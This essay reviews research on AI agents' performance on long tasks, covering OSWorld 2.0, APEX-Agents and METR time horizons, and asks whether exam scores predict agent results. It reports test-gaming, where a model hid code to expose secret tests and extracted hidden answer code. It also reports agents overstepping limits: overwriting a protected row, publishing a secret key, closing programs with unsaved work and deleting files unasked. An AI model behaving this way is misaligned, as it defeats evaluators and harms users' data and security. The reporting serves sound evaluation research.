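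An agent may read an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it later in the task. In the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence, but the exact daily allowances and attachments were no longer right by the time it submitted the form. TravelPlanner, an older test, requires a trip plan that meets many conditions at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual conditions far more often. Albayaydh and colleagues report that later reasoning models reached about 10%, and that adding outside programs to check the plans raised the best result to about 65%. An agent that loses track of conditions may therefore do much better when a separate program checks them.

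When information is missing, it often makes sense to ask for it. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can answer questions, but on a visa-related application, weaker agents submitted the form without the missing financial evidence. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar result from NoisyToolBench, where models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail. In APEX-Agents, however, the instructions don't allow the agent to ask for clarification.

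Some failures come from choosing a bad method. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that agents often wrote improvised scripts where a professional would open specialist software. Shortcuts can also do damage outside the task. One OSWorld 2.0 agent published a software project with a secret access key that it should have removed, and another repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see. Unrequested file deletion was much rarer in APEX-Agents, occurring in 36 of 30,720 runs.

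Finally, agents often stop too early. They fill in the last field and submit without checking the result. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that every model it analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its work about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks. The models that looked most often also got the best marks for presentation.

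Models can also fail by taking too many steps. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, hit the 250-step limit in 29.8% of its APEX-Agents runs, often because it was repeating itself. More steps don't generally seem to help. When Vidgen and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on the same task, the successful runs took about six fewer steps than the failed ones. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

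These accounts come from research groups that categorize failures differently, so they can't be combined into a single ranking of causes. Some also rely on a single run per model. But most of the failures they describe involve skills that exams don't test: finding the relevant facts, noticing that they have changed, and deciding when the work is finished.

### Long, or hard for another reason?

These scores may not all reflect task length, but OSWorld 2.0 offers some evidence that models do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

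But the first of those figures also means that both models failed at least three-quarters of the shorter tasks. XLANG Lab classed a task as easy for people if it takes them under half an hour, and as easy, medium or hard for agents based on the average partial score of five models. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. One reason is that the screen can change between the agent's screenshot and its click. If a pop-up is moving across the screen, its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks, whereas a person can close it easily. Agents also have trouble with video and image editing, because they have to judge the result visually.

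A rough calculation suggests that errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the scores either. Tasks in the older version of OSWorld typically take a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of them. Tasks in the new version are about 48 times as long. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as in Ord's half-life model, Opus 4.8 would complete 0.835⁴⁸, or about 0.02%, of the new tasks. It completed 20.6%. The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, and the typical times are medians, but that would hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

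APEX-Agents also ran each task repeatedly, and its results resemble METR's. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had independently had that same chance of passing, the model would have passed at least one of eight attempts on 89% of the tasks. It did so on only 36.7%, and it passed all eight on 13.4%. An agent that failed at random would complete a long task now and then, so on most of the 63% of tasks it never passed, the model seems to have lacked something it needed.

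Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on Agents' Last Exam by cause, and about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge was a bigger obstacle than carrying out the work. Models can do well on exams that test specialist knowledge and still have this problem, because knowing what a circuit board is for is different from knowing how an engineer would lay one out, and in which program. Graphical software is another obstacle, because it is the main tool named in 34% of the public tasks and agents mostly try to do without it.

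In APEX-Agents, length doesn't predict which profession is hardest. Legal tasks are the longest, at an estimated 2.4 hours, compared with 1.7 for consulting and 1.4 for banking, but the best score was lowest in consulting, at 22.7%, compared with 25.9% in law and 27.3% in banking. AA-Briefcase's projects run over several weeks, but the agent does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry its own earlier work forward, so a mistake in one task can't affect later ones. Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 24 minutes on each task.

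Under30CEO reports that safety filters lowered some models' scores on GDPx tasks in biology, computer security and AI alignment. A model that refuses a biology task fails it, regardless of how long the task is or how much the model knows.

The best way to isolate the effect of length is to hold the task constant. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research on web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other activity. The agents still had access to the information they needed, but they mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Length therefore affects performance in realistic settings, as it did in the running-sum experiment, but the headline scores of the 2026 tests combine its effect with those of knowledge, vision and software.

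### Why a low first score is not a ceiling

People who build benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, so that the benchmark stays useful for a while. Contributors to APEX-Agents could test a draft task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then revise it based on the results. Those three models later scored 18.3% or 18.4%. Contributors couldn't test tasks on the two highest-scoring models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The revisions may have lowered the scores of the three models used for testing, but they can't fully explain the ranking, because Grok 4 wasn't used for testing either and scored only 15.2%.

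The near-zero result on the hardest part of Agents' Last Exam is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sun and colleagues describe that part as the hardest tasks, on which most agents score 0%, and the easiest part as work that current agents can partly do. If they sorted the tasks by how agents had done on them, the low score is partly a result of the sorting. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, a core author, said his team had created the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, and testing that claim requires hard tasks.

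Strict grading lowers the scores further. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria in APEX-Agents on average. Partial credit can overstate how useful an agent's work is, though, because a half-finished expense claim can't be reimbursed. Gemini 3 Flash also met none of the criteria in 40.3% of its runs, partly because many of the tasks have only one or two.

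The strongest reason for caution is how quickly scores have risen. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, completed 44.3% of the tasks, more than twice the best result in June. Another Opus 5 run on the same leaderboard, at the same effort setting, completed only 31.4%, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the conditions of the run. Newer models are hard to compare because Anthropic obtained the 41.7% that Steel.dev lists for Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks, and OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score.

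The best score on Agents' Last Exam rose from 24.0% to 45.9% in about five months, partly because the tasks changed. On the earlier set, which by then had 147 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. On the new set of 122 tasks, the two models passed 43.4% and 42.6%. The new tasks therefore seem easier for them, by perhaps five to eight points. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is still large, and it is a better measure of progress because the tasks were nearly the same.

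Progress on AA-Briefcase is harder to judge. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* uses an Elo rating, which combines the checks with comparisons between pairs of models. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796. A higher rating means that a model does better than its competitors, but the rating doesn't give the share of tasks the model completes, so it can't replace the 3% from June.

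Judging these scores also requires knowing how people would do under the same rules. GAIA's 15% was striking because people scored 92%. Vidgen and colleagues had experts carry out 96 of their tasks to check that the work was possible, but didn't report how many experts met every criterion at the first attempt. The launch article for AA-Briefcase gives no human score either. A professional who had to find every hidden requirement in hundreds of files, without a chance to ask questions or revise the work, would probably miss some too.

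However, rapid gains on one test don't guarantee similar results on the next. By August 2026, the best system had reached 90.2% on the older OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), but that score alone doesn't show that agents can handle longer computer tasks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed more than four-fifths of the older test's two-minute tasks but left about four-fifths of the longer ones in OSWorld 2.0 unfinished.

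## How does progress look when measured by length of task?

Percentages from different benchmarks, such as the two versions of OSWorld, don't form a single series. Forecasters also can't predict how future models will score on tests that nobody has written yet, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out.

METR compares tasks of very different sizes by how long they take a skilled person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of AI results on these tasks the most famous chart in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considers it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

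### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind the chart, used 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and some of these are multiple-choice questions, such as which of four files probably contains a password, so the bottom of METR's scale is much like an exam. Further up, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between formats takes just under an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

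METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and adds a bonus for speed. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, leaving out failed attempts. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, it counts as a 60-minute task, because 60 is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90.

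Agents then attempt each task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Suppose that an agent passes six of eight attempts at a 15-minute task, four of eight at the 60-minute task and two of eight at a four-hour task. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

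Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the example, the odds of success are 3 to 1 on the shortest task, even on the next and 1 to 3 on the longest, so each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by three. The curve that fits has *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.79. The agent's 80% time horizon is about ten minutes, the task length at which the curve gives odds of 4 to 1.

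In its real fits, METR uses all the tasks at once and gives less weight to those from large families of similar tasks. It estimates the uncertainty of a result by refitting the curve to thousands of random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By the same reasoning, all of MMLU is a short task because no answer depends on another, even though its 14,042 questions would take one person almost six working weeks at a minute each.

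### From minutes to a working week

Albayaydh and colleagues note that in early 2025 the leading models passed nearly all of METR's tasks that take people less than about four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. A year later, the best models could do about half of the tasks that take a person a full day.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
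| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first three rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, a January 2026 update in which METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228. The fourth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had reached half that within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

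On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* puts the effect at up to 20% for recent models, so the January figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. That change is small beside a rise from minutes to hours, and it matters less than the width of the confidence intervals. The upper bound for Opus 4.6 is about twelve times the lower bound, because few of the tasks are long enough to show where the model begins to fail. METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

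On 20 November 2026, METR published a version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main result is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. That is near the top of the 15 to 40 hours that Cotra had thought most likely. The figure is second-hand and comes from a changed set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

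### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR has published several doubling times, and the choice between them makes a large difference over a year.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 with older values for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
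| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These figures are compatible because they cover different periods, and growth does seem to have sped up around 2024. But part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original task set and 131 days on the enlarged one. Adding the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between them is faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

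Kwa and colleagues asked when a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 requires 3.4 doublings. That would take about ten months if the horizon doubled every 89 days, or about 22 months if it doubled every 196 days.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

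Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If a set of tasks is unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend stays much the same. This argument is weaker when METR changes the tasks, as the shift from 165 to 131 days shows.

### MMLU and the time horizon side by side

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, only about three points below the estimate for experts, but it failed about half of METR's tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. The exam score made GPT-4 look much closer to doing expert work than it was. METR's announcement of its method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, suggests that the gap arises because agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

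Since then, the best published MMLU scores have risen by about four points, to just above 90%. The best time horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, a roughly 270-fold increase, or eight doublings in about three years. MMLU, which had overstated GPT-4's ability on long tasks, shows little of the improvement in later models.

MMLU had little room left to show the improvement. GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, and Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. Even a model that answered every sound question correctly might only have halved GPT-4's error rate. In the basic formula for errors over many steps, eight doublings of the horizon require eight halvings of the error rate. MMLU questions aren't steps of a task, but a benchmark with so many faulty questions couldn't show an improvement of that size.

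Models also improved at some skills the exam doesn't test, such as recovering from failed actions. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, though its failures were on harder tasks because it had passed the easier ones.

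Still, "four points" and "270 times" are amounts of different things. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a small step in a score can reflect a large gain in ability or very little. This applies to hours as well as percentages. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

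About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 lie in that easy stretch. The other five, from half an hour to 16 hours, are a 32-fold increase, so Fithian's result reduces the contrast with MMLU but doesn't remove it. The contrast also depends on MMLU being saturated. Harder exams distinguished between models for longer, so nobody who followed those would have concluded that progress had stopped.

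### Whose hours are they?

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. In Time Horizon 1.1, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The other 26 times are estimates, even though these long tasks matter most for measuring the latest models.

METR counts only successful attempts, which also affects the times. Of the 558 human attempts on the two sets of longer tasks in the original study, 286 succeeded. People who found a task hard often gave up, so the average time of those who finished may be too short. Kwa and colleagues think this may lead them to underestimate the models.

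Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR's contractors have never seen the project, while people at work usually know theirs well. In a small experiment on five real problems from METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a task at the limit of an eight-hour horizon would take someone who knew the project 27 to 96 minutes.

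METR agrees that its task lengths reflect how long a newcomer would take. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. In the small experiment, the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The scale therefore seems usable if people remember that it measures newcomers' time.

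### Clean tasks and messy ones

Nearly all of METR's tasks up to mid-2026 involve software, machine learning or computer security. A program grades each one, no other people or agents take part, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts. In most tasks, the agent can recover from a single mistake. The clinic errand would be an exception because the website cancels Thursday's appointment as soon as the agent submits the form.

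Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. To test whether its software results applied more widely, METR studied other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The data were less robust but showed a similar pattern, with horizons that grew exponentially but differed greatly in length. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon on software could have a horizon of a few minutes on some other kind of work.

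These results don't show how agents do on tasks that a program can't grade. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and said the poor results didn't surprise him. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems that a computer checks, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research idea is good.

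### Is half the time enough?

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that someone can't easily check. The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always succeeded on could rely on it for those.

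Horizons at an 80% success rate are several times shorter than at 50%, as the figures for Opus 4.5 showed. METR replies that the trend is nearly the same at both rates. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at 99% but has no measurements to confirm this.

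Data from inside AI companies raise some doubt about that expectation. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Much of that gap may arise because newcomers take longer on a task than people who know the project. If they take 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's small experiment, a gap of 2 to 8 times remains.

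Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to each month's two figures, placing each range at its geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

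This calculation uses only two points for each curve, and the 80% values are far shorter than the tasks the figures describe. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents different work in October than in March. But the figures fit both Naam's criticism and METR's trend. Both could be true if agents were quickly learning to complete more long tasks while still failing a sizable share of short ones.

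### When a model cheats

Cheating by models is a problem that has little to do with the length of tasks. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, before its release and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

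The estimated 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. An intermediate treatment gives 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, which would take about twenty months at the rate of progress since 2023. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and the two higher estimates are far above that.

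Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it hasn't done, but counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. METR adds that the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so even the lowest figure depends partly on the test's design.

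## Do exam scores predict success on long tasks?

Exams cost far less to run than task tests, but whether exam scores can replace task tests depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing between two models only needs to know whether the one with the higher exam score also completes more tasks. If a company plans to hand its expense claims over to a model, it needs to know what share of the tasks the model will complete.

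Exam scores could rank models correctly on long tasks without showing what share of the tasks each model would complete. Claude Opus 4.8 completed most of the tasks in the older OSWorld but only about a fifth of those in OSWorld 2.0, so a single exam score can't predict both rates. To forecast the completion rate on a benchmark, researchers first have to fit a formula to results from models already tested on it.

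Researchers usually compare how two benchmarks rank models by calculating a correlation. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. The ordinary version measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

### Six models with nearly the same MMLU score

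*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) collected published scores for twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. It compared their results on five short tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, including MMLU, with their results on four agent tests: a command-line test, two customer-service simulations and SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations between the two groups were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on the command-line test than many of the other models.

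The comparison probably couldn't have detected a positive link even if there was one, because it included so few models and their exam scores were so close together. This is a more likely explanation for the negative correlation than that models with better exam results make worse agents.

The first of these problems is called *range restriction*. A university that admits only applicants with top marks will find that those marks say little about which of its students do well, although they would have said a lot about the applicants it turned away. We can work out the size of the effect. Suppose that a model's task score depends on its exam score along a straight line, plus some scatter from everything else. If *V* is the variation in task scores that comes from differences in exam scores, and *E* is the variation from everything else, the correlation *r* satisfies

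*r*² = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Suppose the correlation between exam scores and long-task scores is 0.9 across a wide range of models, whose exam scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 points. If we set the total variation in task scores to 1, exam scores account for 0.81 of it and other factors account for 0.19. Suppose also that the standard deviation of exam scores among the leading models is only 3 points. Within that group, the variation that exam scores account for shrinks by a factor of 25, to 0.032, while the rest stays at 0.19. The correlation drops to 0.38, even though the relationship between exam and task scores is the same.

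Noise in the exam scores weakens the correlation further. Rewording the prompt can change an MMLU score by 4 or 5 points, more than the difference between 86 and 88. Qin and colleagues also took their scores from the developers' own reports.

The small number of models makes the result unreliable. If the true correlation were 0.38, about one in nine samples of twelve models would show a negative correlation by chance. Some comparisons had fewer than twelve models because developers hadn't published every score. There were twenty correlations, but they came from the same few models, so two or three unusual models could turn many of them negative at once.

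The study also compared two versions of each model. The exam scores come from the *base model*, which has learned from text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. The agent scores come from the finished model. This comparison suits Qin and colleagues' aim of helping developers judge a model before paying for the later training. But it doesn't show how well the finished model's own exam score would have predicted its agent score.

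### Multiple choice about agents' work

Qin and colleagues' benchmark, APTBench, has 5,982 questions made mostly from records of successful work by people and agents. In one kind of question, the model reads the first steps of a software repair and picks the best plan for the next step. The wrong options are plans from later in the same repair. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

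This suggests that MMLU's content matters more than its multiple-choice format, but two problems weaken the evidence. The two correlations describe different groups of models, because four models in the MMLU comparison are missing from the APTBench one, as their base models aren't public. Some APTBench questions also come from the same collection of software faults as SWE-bench Verified.

APTBench predicted performance on long tasks better when Qin and colleagues left out the questions with the longest inputs. In one group of these questions, models had to write the next command after a long history. GLM-4.5's base model got none of them right, although the finished GLM-4.5 was among the best models on SWE-bench Verified. The later training evidently gave GLM-4.5 a skill that its base model couldn't show.

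*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that can read images. The benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, games, robots and first-person videos. It was run on 22 models, with some counted twice because they were tested both with and without written reasoning. The models' ranking differed substantially from their rankings on GPQA Diamond and on MMMU-Pro, an exam with pictures. It was closer to their ranking on SpatialWorld, where models act in a simulator. Most mistakes came from misreading the scene, such as the position of a button or the direction of a movement, which a written exam can't test.

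This is only indirect evidence about long tasks, since AgentVQA is itself a set of separate questions. Its ranking of models also differs from that of some agent tests. Claude Opus 4.8 led OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 but came thirteenth of 22 on AgentVQA, behind several much smaller models.

### How PACE chooses a hundred questions

The best evidence for a strong link comes from PACE, which uses results on individual test items rather than exam averages. Song and colleagues recorded how 14 models did on each of 44,238 items from 19 short benchmarks, including MMLU. They also had every model's score on four agent benchmarks, and aimed to find 100 items that predict a model's score on each one.

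The procedure sets one model aside and works with the other 13:

1. For each item, it calculates the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on that item and their scores on the agent benchmark. It ignores the sign, so an item that good agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right.
2. It fills one list with the items that have the strongest correlations.
3. It fills a second list by multiplying each correlation by a measure of how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results. Such an item is informative about the models in general as well as about the one agent benchmark.
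4. It fits a regression to each list. A regression gives every input a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known agent scores.
5. It predicts the score of the model it set aside, using a weighted average of the two regressions.

Song and colleagues repeated this until each of the 14 models had been set aside once. Testing on a model that wasn't used to select the items is essential because there are so many items and so few models. Even if none of the 44,238 items had any real connection with agent scores, roughly a hundred would still show a correlation of about 0.75 or more by luck. One standard method, *lasso*, selects and weights the items in a single step. It ranked the 14 models almost perfectly when fitted to all of them (0.99), but its average rank correlation for models left out of the fitting was 0.46.

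PACE did much better on unseen models:

| Agent benchmark | The agent's task | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions by browsing and using tools | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repair software, with pictures in the fault report | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
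| SWT-Bench | Write tests that expose a fault | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

An average error under 4 points is only limited evidence that PACE works, because the models' scores were close together. On SWE-bench Verified, lasso's predictions were off by only 2.8 points on average, but their rank correlation was 0.15, hardly better than a random order. The rank correlations and the share of correctly ordered pairs are better evidence.

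### Was MMLU any use?

MMLU is the largest of the 19 sources, but it supplied few, if any, of the selected items. The main source was PlanBench, a test of planning, which supplied 37 of the 100 items for GAIA and 56 for SWT-Bench. From the counts that Song and colleagues give for other sources and for each ability, we can calculate that MMLU supplied none of the 100 items for SWT-Bench, and at most two for SWE-bench Multimodal, three for GAIA and seven for SWE-bench Verified. Even those few may have come from GPQA or several other short tests instead.

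Many of the chosen items have little to do with the task they predict. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only test of software repair, but 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict it are visual puzzles or questions about pictures of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models most sharply, while most of the models could already do the ordinary programming items.

Items like these can predict software repair if the scores share a *common factor*, a general strength that makes some models better than others at many tasks. A model's result on a hard visual puzzle would then be evidence of its general strength, and so of its chances of repairing software. The high correlation between the two parts of MMLU in the Paquin and Jain audit fits this idea.

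A common factor would also help explain why the link between exam scores and task performance seems strong in some comparisons and weak in others. Leading models from the same year differ much less in general ability than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, so their ranking on a particular task depends more on what each developer trained its model to do.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 at the bank

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what links exam performance to task completion. They studied 15 models from eight families on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow the bank's rules. Each model had 96 or 97 conversations.

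Every model received two sets of seven scores. One set came from short tests, with MMLU-Pro as the measure of knowledge. For the other, an AI system judged the conversations on how well the agent carried out seven operations, such as keeping track of the situation, planning, and recovering from errors. An operation scored 1 if the agent fully met the requirement, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it did not. *Action selection*, for example, measured whether the agent chose a suitable and permitted next action, with the right details.

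Two models with almost the same knowledge score behaved very differently:

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 77.1 | 63.4 |
| Action selection | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| Monitoring progress | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Recovering from errors | 40.7 | 69.4 |

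Across all 15 models, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and action selection is 0.41. With so few models, leaving out one can make the correlation look weak or fairly strong. Removing only MiniMax M3, which is last on both measures, lowers it to 0.16, while removing only Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it to 0.62.

Scores on IFBench, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, have a correlation of −0.66 with action selection. Following instructions well surely doesn't make an agent choose worse actions. The three Claude models are among the four lowest on IFBench and the five highest on action selection, so the correlation probably reflects how Anthropic trains its models more than any effect of following instructions. PACE can use this pattern because it ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, while an ordinary exam average can't because it counts every right answer in the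 model's favour.

### How much does watching the agent add?

Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's average score on the banking tasks. They left out one model family at a time when fitting the formula, so the formula for predicting Claude Opus 5's score was fitted without data from any Claude model.

| Information used | Average error | Rank correlation | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
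| Only the average of the other models | 8.5 points | – | – |
| The seven short-test scores | 6.9 points | 0.42 | 38% |
| The seven operation scores | 4.8 points | 0.69 | 70% |
| Both sets | 4.6 points | 0.78 | 73% |

Scores on the short tests clearly give some information about performance on the banking tasks. They predicted action selection and planning better than they predicted error recovery or stopping at the right time. The researchers learned much more from observing the agent at work, and the short tests added little to what they learned that way.

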